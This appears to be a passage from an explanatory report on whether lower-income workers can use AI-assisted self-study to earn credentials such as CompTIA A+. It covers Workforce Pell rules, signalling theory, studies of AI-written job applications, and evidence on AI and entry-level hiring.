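The CompTIA A+ is a good test of what enrolment costs, because people can earn the same credential through self-study or a course. Suppose the shop worker studies for 120 hours, at eight hours a week after work. That total is twice CompTIA's upper estimate for its most complete study package, which is for people with no experience. To take a free course like the one at Per Scholas instead, she would have to give up 30 hours a week of work at $15 an hour.

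| | Studying alone | A free 12-week course |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Free videos and a chatbot | Free to her, about $8,000 to funders |
| Exam fees | $530, or more if she fails | None |
| Time until the exam | 15 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Pay she gives up | None | $5,400 |
| Help finding a job | None | Staff with employer contacts |

Studying alone costs her about a tenth as much, but it isn't faster because she has little time in the evenings. People offered a Per Scholas place gained $42,000 over ten years, even after subtracting the pay they gave up while training. If she could get a place and afford 12 weeks on a lower income, the free course would probably be the better choice.

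Many people can't get a place or can't afford the lost pay, so their realistic choice is between studying alone and doing nothing. If they study alone, they risk $530, and the main question is how much the certificate is worth to local employers.

### Public money for short courses

Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, used to require a programme of at least 15 weeks and 600 hours. Since July 2026, a new version called Workforce Pell has covered shorter job training. The U.S. Department of Education's final rule, *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026), requires a programme to last at least 8 but less than 15 weeks and include 150 to 599 hours of instruction. The state governor and then the federal government must approve it.

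Programmes must also show that at least 70% of students finish and at least 70% find a job within six months. Tuition and fees can't exceed the median earnings of working graduates, adjusted for local prices, minus 150% of the federal poverty line for a single person. This is stricter than the test Brookings describes, which only requires graduates' earnings to exceed tuition.

With the 2025 poverty line of $15,650, the amount subtracted from median earnings is $23,475. A nursing assistant who works 30 hours a week at $20 an hour earns $31,200 a year. If that were the median, the college could charge up to $7,725. At 22 hours a week, annual earnings would be $22,880, which is less than the amount subtracted, so the programme would lose its eligibility. The test should keep public money away from courses that lead to part-time or very low-paid work. It may also make colleges wary of admitting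 people who are likely to struggle, since every dropout counts equally against the course.

Few programmes have qualified for Workforce Pell Grants so far. NPR's *Federal money for workforce training begins, but few programs qualify* (2026) reported that only 12 states had set up a way for colleges to apply when the scheme opened. According to the education news site EdNC, as of August Pennsylvania had approved two of 40 submissions, and the North Carolina Department of Commerce (2026) was reviewing applications quarterly, with many from its first round still undecided. The first programmes to win federal approval trained emergency medical technicians in Iowa and medical assistants in Indiana. The U.S. Department of Education estimated in *What types of programs could be eligible for Workforce Pell Grants?* (2025) that several hundred to a few thousand programmes could eventually qualify.

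By October, five Texas community colleges could use Workforce Pell grants. *Texas students can use Workforce Pell for job training* (Dey, 2026) lists the courses, which train power line workers, phlebotomists, pharmacy technicians, machinists, welders, and heating and air conditioning installers. Learning most of these jobs requires equipment or patients, so the grants mainly pay for skills that a chatbot can't teach. IT support programmes were among those awaiting federal approval in August.

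Pell grants for short-term job training are small. ABC News' *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training* (2026) cites an analysis by the think tank New America that puts the maximum award at $1,260 for eight weeks and $4,310 for 14 weeks. It also describes Sydney Webb, a 26-year-old bartender who halved her working hours to take an eight-week nursing assistant course in North Carolina. The registration fee was $255, and she also had to pay for scrubs, a stethoscope, special shoes, a background check and a state exam. If she normally made $600 a week, she would have lost $2,400 in income, nearly twice the largest grant for a course of that length.

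Workforce Pell grants go through colleges to students on approved programmes, so people studying on their own can't use them to buy exam vouchers. The rule also excludes correspondence courses and "direct assessment", in which a college awards a credential for what students can show they know, without counting hours of teaching. A college therefore can't enrol people who taught themselves, test them and claim the grant. It also can't hand the programme to an AI tutoring company, because an outside organisation that isn't itself eligible may provide no more than 25% of a programme, unless the programme is part of a registered apprenticeship. The college can presumably still buy tutoring software for its own instructors to use.

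The U.S. Department of Education's *Workforce Pell Grant Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2026) also rules out non-credit and remedial courses, which excludes some of the people Congress meant to help. NPR visited a non-credit nursing assistant class in St. Paul, Minnesota, that cost more than $1,000. Employers paid for most of the students, but an unemployed mother of two was using her tax refund. Remedial teaching outside the required coursework, including English lessons, doesn't raise a student's grant, so adults with weak basic skills have to get that help somewhere else first.

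Some public programmes can pay for an exam without a course. Veterans can claim back the cost of many licensing and certification tests under the GI Bill, and the Army's credentialing scheme pays for exams too. The University of Arizona's *CompTIA Online Training* directs students on military funding to a separate page for exam vouchers, because some schemes don't allow a course and a voucher in one purchase. For civilians, the best chance is a local job centre. Under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training, centres may cover test fees for people they have signed up, depending on local budgets and policy. A self-taught learner should ask before she pays for a voucher.

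### When self-study can replace a formal credential

A learner must be able to take the qualifying exam without first completing a course. This is the easiest condition to check and the only one that talent cannot overcome. It rules out nursing and, in most places, electrical work. It helps to check this before studying, because a chatbot will teach pharmacology to someone who is not eligible to take the nursing exam.

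Employers also have to trust the exam, which usually means it has to be supervised. NCSBN makes nursing candidates seal their phones and watches in plastic bags and bars them from touching any device, even during breaks. CompTIA's certification has outside accreditation, according to ANSI's *CompTIA A+ Core Series*. Someone can learn to balance accounts at home and apply for bookkeeping jobs without any credential, but there is no single test that most employers would accept as proof of skill. A free certificate for finishing an online course is no substitute, since a chatbot could have answered the quizzes.

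The learner also needs to be able to practise the skill itself. Spreadsheets, accounts and code need only a computer. IT support also involves hardware, which makes up a quarter of the first A+ exam, but a learner can practise installing memory on an old desktop that she isn't afraid to break. Learners can study the theory of drawing blood or welding on a phone, but they can't learn to do either alone, because beginners need a supervisor and somewhere they can safely make mistakes.

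Finally, employers have to hire on the result, which is the condition a learner can least control. Software meets the practice condition as well as any occupation does, but most of its openings are for experienced people. IT support looks more promising for someone without a degree, though a 13% difference in the chance of being hired won't help her much if few local firms are taking beginners. Before paying $530, the shop worker could read 20 current adverts for help-desk jobs within reach of her home and count how many ask for A+, how many insist on a degree, and how many want two years' experience.

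## How employers judge certificates and AI-assisted applications

Suppose the shop worker passes both A+ exams and applies for a help-desk job. The employer can't see how good she is at fixing computers. It has only a résumé listing her certification and perhaps a cover letter. The certification helps her less if someone without the skill could easily have earned it too. AI worsens this problem by helping unskilled people produce the same letters, test scores and course certificates as skilled ones.

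### Spence's signalling model

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence published the standard account of how credentials work as signals. In his model, employers can learn about an applicant's ability from a credential only if less able people find it harder to get. Suppose a credential brings $10,000 in extra pay. The effort of earning it is equivalent to a $6,000 cost for an able applicant and a $14,000 cost for a less able one, who needs more time and more attempts.

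| | Able applicant | Less able applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost without AI | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| Gain without AI | $4,000 | −$4,000 |
| Cost if AI does most of the work | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Gain if AI does most of the work | $9,000 | $9,000 |

Without AI, only able applicants gain by getting the credential, so employers can treat anyone who has it as able, even if the course taught nothing useful. If AI cuts the cost to about $1,000 for able and less able applicants alike, both get the credential and employers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

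Suppose able workers are worth $10,000 a year more to an employer than less able ones, and one applicant in four is able. Once everyone has the credential, the average holder is worth only $2,500 more than a less able worker, so the most an employer will pay for the credential falls from $10,000 to $2,500. After the $1,000 cost, every holder gains $1,500, whereas able applicants used to gain $4,000 and less able ones nothing. Everyone still has to get the credential, because employers would assume that anyone without it was less able.

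Employers learn something from a credential only when the extra pay it brings is more than it costs able people to earn and less than it costs everyone else. A lower cost therefore doesn't by itself make the credential less informative. If AI cut the cost to $1,000 for able applicants and left it at $14,000 for others, employers would learn just as much and able applicants would spend less.

This simple version also assumes that a credential's cost depends only on ability. If an able shop worker had to give up $5,400 in wages to take a full-time course, the credential would cost her $11,400 in all. She wouldn't get it, and employers would wrongly assume she was less able. Studying at home with an AI tutor would let her keep those wages, so AI could make credentials a better guide to the ability of people like her.

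In economists' other main theory, human capital, training makes people more productive and employers pay for the skill itself. An AI tutor that helps someone learn a skill faster still gives the employer a skilled worker. A chatbot that answers the test questions only makes it easier to look skilled, but the employer sees the same line on the résumé in both cases.

### Pay and non-degree credentials

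Both theories predict that people with credentials earn more, but they differ on which credentials should matter. *The Market Value of Non-Degree Credentials* (Levy Yeyati, Seyal and Henn, 2025), the Brookings study that produced the 6.8% figure for workers without a bachelor's degree, compared pay across 37.7 million US résumés. A worker's first credential was associated with 3.8% higher pay if it was relevant to the job and 1.8% if it wasn't. Each additional relevant credential was associated with another 1.0%, and additional irrelevant ones with no further increase.

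Extra certifications went with higher pay only when they were relevant to the job, as human capital theory predicts. Certificates and digital badges, which people often get for short online courses, went with a one-off pay premium whatever the subject. That looks more like signalling, since a first certificate may show that someone finishes things, while a fifth adds little.

A 6.8% premium would be worth about $3,200 a year to someone earning $47,150, the median for jobs that require just a high school diploma. But the data company estimated pay from each person's job title, employer, location and seniority, so the premium mostly reflects that people with credentials hold better-paid jobs. When the researchers compared people within the same occupation, the 3.8% figure fell to 1.9%. This drop matters less for the shop worker, who wants to change occupation.

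The definition of "relevant" is a bigger problem. A credential counts as relevant if it is more common in the holder's current occupation than among workers in general. If the shop worker gets her A+ and moves to a help desk, the credential is relevant, but if nobody hires her and she stays in the shop, it is irrelevant. So the gap between 3.8% and 1.8% partly reflects whether the credential led to a job in its field, which a learner can't know in advance. Some people will also have earned the credential after getting the job.

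The averages also hide large differences between credentials. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sigelman and colleagues of more than 23,000 credentials, only 12% of which delivered significant pay gains. The top tenth were worth nearly $5,000 a year.

### Showing a Coursera certificate on LinkedIn

Résumé figures can't show whether a certificate caused higher pay. Athey and Palikot (2024), in *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market*, avoided this problem by experimenting on people who all had certificates already. They worked with the online course company Coursera and about 880,000 learners who had completed courses in business, computing or data between September 2022 and March 2023. About 90% of the learners lived in a developing country, and the rest had no college degree.

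Coursera prompted a random half of the learners to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile, which they could do in two clicks. It also told them that profiles with credentials got six times as many views. The other half had to copy and paste a link. The researchers could track jobs only for the roughly 40,000 learners who had given Coursera their LinkedIn address, and they checked those profiles 8 to 12 months later.

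Among these learners, the prompt raised the share reporting a new job from about 17.3% to 18.3%, an increase of 1 percentage point, or 6%. The increase was slightly larger, at 1.2 points, for technology and management jobs, which were closer to what the courses taught.

The prompt changed whether employers could see a certificate, but not who earned one or what they learned. The result therefore suggests that employers respond to the certificate as a signal. It can't show that taking a Coursera course helps people find work, because both groups had taken the same courses.

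The researchers also predicted each learner's chance of finding a new job without the prompt and split the group into thirds:

| Predicted chance of a new job | Found one without the prompt | Gain from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Highest third | 31.6% | 0.4 points |
| Middle third | 12.0% | 0.7 points |
| Lowest third | 11.0% | 1.3 points |

The lowest third gained about 11%, the only one of the three gains that chance can't easily explain. Athey and Palikot conclude that displaying certificates most helps the people with the worst prospects, which would be good news for lower-income learners. But the differences between the thirds could be due to chance, and the lowest third did almost as well as the middle one without the prompt. More than half of the tracked learners said they had a bachelor's degree or higher, so even the lowest third doesn't represent adults with few qualifications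 well.

It is hard to believe that the certificates alone produced an effect this large. The prompt raised the share of people displaying one by just 2.8 percentage points. Athey and Palikot estimate that, for people who displayed a certificate because of the prompt, doing so raised the chance of a new job by about 24 points, though the estimate is very imprecise. That would more than double their chances, even though 82% of the certificates were for single courses. Only about 12% of all learners had their certificate viewed by someone else who came from LinkedIn.

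The prompt may therefore have worked in other ways, perhaps by getting people to look for jobs or to report on LinkedIn jobs they had already found. The researchers tested part of this. Profiles were almost equally long in the two groups, and the gain remained, though less certain, when they counted only jobs that started at least four months later. They could not check how hard people were looking for jobs.

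The results also come from a time when few learners had a chatbot that could do their coursework. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, partway through the experiment. Employers may trust an online certificate less now, but adding one to a profile takes two clicks, so even a small chance of a benefit is worth the effort.

### AI skills on invented CVs

Listing AI skills is another easy way to improve an application. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the UK and the US, and asked which candidate they would interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. Some CVs didn't mention AI. Others listed AI skills with no proof, or with a certificate from LinkedIn, a technology company or a university.

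AI skills on a CV raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. Recruiters had to choose one CV from each pair, so two equal candidates would each have had a 50% chance. The effect was strongest for software engineers and weakest for graphic designers, where many recruiters were suspicious of AI.

The largest gains, of up to 25 points, went to office assistants without a degree who had a university certificate in AI. Stephany and colleagues suggest that such a certificate can partly make up for a missing bachelor's degree. Their own estimates, however, show that simply claiming AI skills worked nearly as well. For an office applicant with a 40% chance of being picked, the two estimates imply gains of

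25 points with a university certificate, and 23 points with an unproven claim.

For these applicants, certificates from LinkedIn and technology companies came out lower than the unproven claim, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

The Microsoft AI Economy Institute funded the research, and Microsoft sells AI tools. The choices were also hypothetical. Recruiters lost nothing by picking a weak candidate, and they couldn't test anyone's claims. The less-educated office applicants had a vocational certificate in office administration and, if young, three to five years of relevant experience, which the shop worker lacks. Stephany and colleagues also cite *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, a field experiment by Firpo and colleagues, which found that the value of AI skills depends heavily on context.

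Even if the effect is real, it probably won't last. A candidate who listed AI skills beat one who didn't, but neither would have gained if both had listed them. In Spence's terms, if recruiters reward a claim that takes no effort to make, everyone will soon make it. The advantage also depended on how often recruiters used AI. Those who used it monthly or less gave AI-skilled candidates only a small edge, choosing them about 50% to 55% of the time, while those who used it at least weekly picked AI-skilled software engineers close to 75% of the time.

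### Help with spelling and grammar

Applicants can also use AI to write their applications. Better writing might help them by making it easier for an employer to see what they can do, in which case help with writing makes hiring more accurate. Or the employer might treat good writing as a sign of a good worker, in which case the same help hides the difference between strong and weak applicants.

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a trial run in 2021, before ChatGPT, on an online freelancing site. A random half of 480,948 new job seekers got a tool that underlined errors in their profiles and suggested corrections. They were 8% more likely to be hired than those without it, with a plausible range of 3% to 13%. Employers' average rating of the people they hired was 8.84 out of 10 in both groups.

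If the tool had misled employers into hiring worse workers, those ratings should have fallen. The researchers conclude that it made applicants' existing skills easier to see. That matters for lower-income learners because the weakest writers improved the most, and fewer than a fifth of the job seekers came from English-speaking countries. But the trial doesn't show whether the extra hires came at the expense of other applicants. The tool also only corrected what people had written, while a chatbot can write all of it for them.

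### Cover letters written by AI

In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for short remote jobs, gave workers on its higher-tier paid plans a button that wrote a cover letter for the job they were looking at. Employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed more than 5 million applications sent over eight months around the launch and measured how closely each letter matched the wording of the job advert.

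Before the button launched, employers were more likely to contact people who sent well-matched letters. Afterwards, that link was 52% weaker. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without the button may have come from ChatGPT, but people who still wrote their own probably got less credit for them too. Employers who had hired on the site before the launch discounted letters more than new employers did, perhaps because they knew what letters used to look like.

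Access to the button seemed to raise a worker's chance of hearing from an employer by about 5%, but this result didn't hold up in the researchers' own checks. The button clearly improved the letters of people who had previously written generic ones, which made everyone's letters more alike. Most workers sent the AI's draft with few or no changes. Those who spent longer editing were more likely to get an offer, though they may also have wanted the job more.

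*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from coding jobs on the same site and found that good letters were a sign of good workers before language models spread. People who spent more time on an application wrote a more tailored one and were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. A letter one standard deviation more tailored than average helped a worker as much as cutting their price by $26, on jobs where most people asked for between $30 and $250. After language models spread, tailored letters no longer predicted whether the work would be completed.

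They then used a model of the market before AI to estimate what would happen if letters told employers nothing at all:

| | Change if letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | 19% lower |
| Hiring of the least able fifth of workers | 14% higher |
| Average pay | 5% lower |
| Jobs filled | 1.5% lower |
| Benefit to employers | Less than 1% higher |

Able workers lose because they tend to charge more. When letters don't justify the price, employers pick cheaper people, who are less able on average. Employers end up about as well off, because the lower pay roughly makes up for the weaker work.

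The simulation describes an extreme case, and the actual market has changed less. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or pay in the months after the launch. Both results can be right, since only 17% of applications used the button and employers still had other information to use. Cui and colleagues also didn't measure whether the people hired were less able, which is the main loss that Galdin and Silbert predict.

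These are short online jobs, and Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers on the site get around 60 applications within minutes. A local firm with eight applicants for a help-desk job can phone all of them, so it relies less on cover letters.

### When AI makes skilled applicants easier to spot

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that AI doesn't always make applications less informative. They describe the quality of an application as

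effort + expertise + boost from AI + luck

The employer wants to know only the applicant's expertise. How well a letter written with AI shows this depends on whether AI helps experts or beginners more. Suppose that, ignoring luck, an expert's letter scores 8 without AI and a beginner's scores 4.

| AI adds | Expert's letter | Beginner's letter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 points to both | 11 | 7 | 4 |
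| 1 point to the expert, 4 to the beginner | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 points to the expert, 1 to the beginner | 12 | 5 | 7 |

If AI helps both equally, the employer can still tell them apart. The employer loses information only in the third row and gains some in the fourth.

In one experiment, job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors judged each writer's expertise, and the researchers compared these judgments with the writers' actual experience. When writers could use ChatGPT, the evaluators' mistakes rose by 4% to 9%. AI helped people with less expertise slightly more, although the evidence for that difference is weak.

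Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT instead helped experts more than beginners, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately. An experienced bookkeeper may struggle to describe what she knows in her second language, and a chatbot can help her do so, whereas a beginner has less to describe. Skilled immigrants are therefore among those most likely to gain from writing applications with AI.

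Employers also use AI to read applications. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models tend to favour AI-written text when they screen résumés. An applicant who writes her own résumé could therefore rank lower for reasons unrelated to the job. Employers can reduce the problem considerably by changing the model's instructions or taking a majority vote among several models, but applicants have no way to know whether they have.

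### Tests taken without supervision

Online certificates and tests have the same weakness as cover letters, since a chatbot can answer the questions. Many people will break the rules when nobody is watching. About a third of the programmers did so in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, where much less than a job was at stake.

An invented example shows how quickly cheating makes a test useless. Suppose 100 people take an online bookkeeping test, and 30 of them can keep books. Of these, 90% pass. Of the 70 who can't, 10% pass by luck. The test produces 34 passes, and 27 of those people have the skill:

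27 ÷ (27 + 7) = 79%

Now suppose half of the 70 use a chatbot and all of them pass. That adds 35 passes, and another 3.5 or so come from luck among the other half:

27 ÷ (27 + 35 + 3.5) = 41%

An employer who still trusted the test would now be wrong more often than right. A pass would also help the 27 skilled people much less, even though they did nothing different.

Exam boards have started to respond to the same problem in schools. The Caribbean Examinations Council (CXC) is dropping its traditional school-based assessment in most subjects, according to Jamaica Star's *CXC ditches traditional SBA for most subjects amid AI concerns* (2026). England's exams regulator, Ofqual, wrote to exam boards in November about AI in work that pupils do outside exams (*Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments*, 2026).

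Cheating is harder in supervised exams, but still possible. Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026) reports that boards in England must train invigilators to deal with wearable technology before next summer's exams. Universities disagree about whether to return to in-person exams. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost argues that they test students' skills poorly, after a regulator criticised universities' current assessments.

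The provost may be right about university essays, which test skills that a three-hour exam can't. This limit of exams matters less for the shop worker, because her A+ exams include practical tasks and employers know she took them under supervision. AI tutoring may even make such exams more useful to poorer learners. It lowers the cost of preparing without making it much easier to cheat, so more people with the ability to pass can afford to take the exams, and employers can still trust a pass.

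### What employers rely on instead

When cover letters become less informative, employers look for evidence that is harder to fake. After Freelancer.com launched its AI cover letter button, the link between workers' reputation scores, which are based on past jobs and reviews, and their chances of hearing from an employer became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers. In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators who knew that candidates could use ChatGPT wanted 6% to 9% more of the costlier checks, such as background investigations.

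Some employers have added their own tests, and AI makes these cheaper too. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI interviewer that questions candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and, for technical jobs, sets a short coding task. It then rates each skill for the recruiter. Two of the researchers work for micro1, the company that makes the interviewer.

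In the first of two experiments, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly chose which recruiters would see the results. A hiring manager then interviewed all the finalists without knowing which recruiter had picked each one. Of the finalists chosen with the AI report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen from résumés. In the second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job, the gain was 20 percentage points, though chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten.

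The AI interview helped most with junior candidates. When a model using only résumé-type information compared two junior candidates from the company's past records, one who had passed the final interview and one who had failed, it picked the one who passed 62% of the time. Adding the AI interview raised that to 79%. For more senior candidates, accuracy rose from 78% to 86%. Junior candidates have short résumés, so employers learn more from testing them. The same should be true of self-taught people, who have even less to put on a résumé.

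In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who completed an interview had also listed a required skill, such as JavaScript, that they showed no sign of having. A human expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments on whether people had a skill. So employers have good reason to doubt the kind of unproven skills that recruiters rewarded generously in Stephany and colleagues' experiment.

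The researchers didn't track how well people did once hired, and passing an interview is only a rough guide to that. Candidates take the AI interview remotely, with software monitoring for cheating, so it is less secure than an exam taken in a hall.

The interview's biggest drawback is the burden it puts on applicants. Three-quarters of those invited never completed it. Aka and colleagues cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues in which requiring an AI-scored interview cut the share of people who continued their application by about 53%, with the largest drops among women and the best-qualified applicants. At 35 minutes each, 50 applications would take the shop worker 29 hours. Someone who already has a job can skip the interview, but the shop worker may have no better way to show what she can do.

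Employers could also go back to asking for degrees. Indeed's adjusted figures show little sign of that so far, and none of these hiring experiments tested it. AI also makes degrees less reliable as evidence of skill, since students do much of the work unsupervised. But a degree usually takes years and includes some supervised exams, so it is still harder to fake than a cover letter or a short online certificate. An employer with hundreds of similar applications may screen by degree simply because it is quick.

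### Who gains and who loses

AI-written applications help skilled workers who write badly explain what they can do, but they also help unskilled applicants hide their lack of skill. Able people with no other evidence of their ability are worse off, because a careful letter was one of the few free ways they could stand out.

Self-taught learners with little money often have no degree, no work history in the field and nobody to recommend them. If employers put more weight on any of these, such learners will fall further behind, even if AI tutoring has made them as capable as other applicants. They should do better if employers move to supervised tests, which measure the skill directly and don't depend on where someone learned it.

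In Spence's model, however, able people get the credential because it costs them less than it brings in, which assumes they can pay up front. The shop worker might be sure that the A+ would earn back its $530 fee within months and still not have $530. A better-off applicant who is no more able could pay it. Who covers the fee matters more as employers rely more on paid exams. Per Scholas pays it for its learners, but Workforce Pell grants don't cover it for people who taught themselves.

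## AI's effect on entry-level skilled jobs

The shop worker could pass both exams and impress employers, and still find that no help desk near her is hiring beginners. AI could either increase or reduce the number of jobs open to beginners. It lets people with less schooling do harder work, which might persuade employers to hire them for jobs that used to go to graduates. But it can also answer routine support requests and write simple code, the work beginners used to learn on.

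### A business problem in Argentina

The most direct evidence that AI can make up for schooling comes from the online experiment that Cruces and colleagues ran in late 2025. The less educated group had finished high school, and some had completed less than half of a degree or similar course. The more educated group had completed more than half of such a course.

Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to read a report containing text, a chart and a table, work out what had gone wrong and write a reply proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4.1 assistant that already had the report. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. The top third in each group won gift cards worth about $18, more than 15 hours' pay at the Argentine minimum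 wage.

The table gives scores in standard deviations above the average for less educated people who had no access to AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Follow-up questions, no earlier access to AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up questions, after access to AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

On this task, less educated people with the assistant wrote much better replies than more educated people without it. In practice, an employer would be comparing a high school graduate and a college graduate who both have a chatbot, and their replies would then be almost equally good.

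Without the assistant, the less educated group kept 0.17 SD of the 1.24 SD gain, or about a seventh. They kept it only on the question that asked them to explain the cause of the problem, and were no better at reading the chart or remembering facts. The follow-up was given immediately after the task, so it didn't measure whether this gain would last even a week.

Of the people who used the assistant, 64% submitted its reply copied in full, and less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to do so than more educated users. Both groups sent about three messages on average, but the more educated gave the assistant more detailed instructions about how to reason through the problem. An employer might reasonably question paying someone to paste an email into a chatbot when the boss could do it. But real jobs usually involve more, including finding the information that the researchers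 supplied in advance.

### Why equal scores may not lead to equal jobs

Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that equal scores on one task don't imply equal pay or equal chances of being hired. Everyone does the same task in experiments like the Argentine one, but workers with different levels of experience do different tasks. A junior analyst cleans data and builds models, while a senior analyst interprets the results and advises clients. AI can do more of the junior's work, so it could help juniors most in an experiment and still leave fewer jobs for them.

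These experiments also can't record a company's decision not to hire. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, which Cruces and colleagues cite, an AI assistant helped novices resolve at least 30% more problems an hour. If the number of problems stayed the same, 77 novices could then do the work of 100:

100 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 77

The company might instead offer more support because it had become cheaper, and keep all 100 agents. We can't tell which from the study, because it measured how well agents worked, not how many the company later hired.

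Lichtinger also sees a hopeful possibility that AI could reduce the expertise some jobs require, so that more people can enter them. The extra competition would push down pay in occupations that were hard to get into, so people already in them would lose, but newcomers could still gain. If bookkeeping pay fell from $50,000 to $42,000, the shop worker who became a bookkeeper would still earn more than the roughly $31,000 a year they made at $15 an hour. In Lichtinger's own model, easier entry narrows pay gaps while AI's effect on productivity widens them, and he regards the net result as an open question.

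AI doesn't always help beginners most. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers. In a Kenyan experiment, AI business advice raised the profits and revenues of owners already doing well and lowered those of struggling owners. A researcher replying to Lichtinger suggests that AI helps less skilled people catch up on well-defined problems, where its answers are more often right and mistakes are easier to spot. The Argentine task was well defined, with one underlying cause and all the evidence on the page. But a struggling shop owner has to choose among a chatbot's many suggestions, which takes judgment that beginners lack.

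### Payroll records of young workers

The clearest sign that AI is reducing openings for beginners comes from payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the US. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with those of the same age in less exposed occupations. By September 2025, employment in the exposed group had fallen 16% relative to the other group, while employment of experienced workers had held steady.

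*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) put the gap at 19% in August 2026, up from 13% in the first version a year earlier. Part of the gap can come from growth in the less exposed group, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. For example, if each group started with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would leave the exposed group with 89.

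The employment gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer beginners rather than firing them, according to Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), quoting Ars Technica. Pay has changed less than employment. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, such as accounting and reception work. Employment of young workers has been flat or rising in occupations where people use AI to help them do their tasks better, such as nursing. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was rising in jobs such as health aide.

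Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI most easily replaces codified knowledge, the kind people learn from books, and that experienced workers are safer because they rely more on what they learned through practice. If that is right, it is bad news for people who teach themselves with a chatbot. Chatbots teach codified knowledge best, so the skills that are easiest to learn this way tend to be ones that employers can get from a chatbot too.

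The study may not show how older beginners are doing, because it sorts workers by age and not by experience. It counts a 38-year-old starting her first IT job with people who have been in IT for 15 years, so the stable figures for older workers don't guarantee that older beginners are doing well. The 38-year-old might have an advantage over a 22-year-old because she has dealt with customers for years, or a disadvantage because employers expect beginners to be young.

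### Job adverts and the missing office jobs

Job adverts show a similar decline in software. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*, cites research by the Burning Glass Institute and the nonprofit Girls Who Code, which found that postings for beginner developers fell 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped. Some remaining entry-level jobs have also become harder to get. The consulting firm PwC calls this "seniorization", and its US head of AI told Fortune that employers are changing what they ask for in entry-level roles, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'*

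*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report on office work as a whole. The Burning Glass Institute produced it with RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former Commerce Secretary, helped to found. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

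That report found less dramatic changes for beginners. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. If 40% of an industry's postings had been for beginners, a 3% to 8% fall in that share would leave it at 37% to 39%. A learner would barely notice this on its own, but any fall in the total number of postings would add to it.

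Employers give a more positive account. Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring staff. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that, among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025 and 13% said it fell.

The survey and the payroll data can both be right, because the survey counts employers and the payroll data count workers. If nine small firms each hired one more beginner and one large firm hired 50 fewer, 90% of employers would report an increase while 41 jobs disappeared. The survey also covers entry-level work of every kind, including jobs that AI hardly affects. Executives may be reluctant to say they have stopped hiring young people.

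Demand for white-collar workers has also picked up recently. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. That is only one month's data, and the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%. The openings figures also don't separate entry-level jobs from those for experienced workers.

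### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

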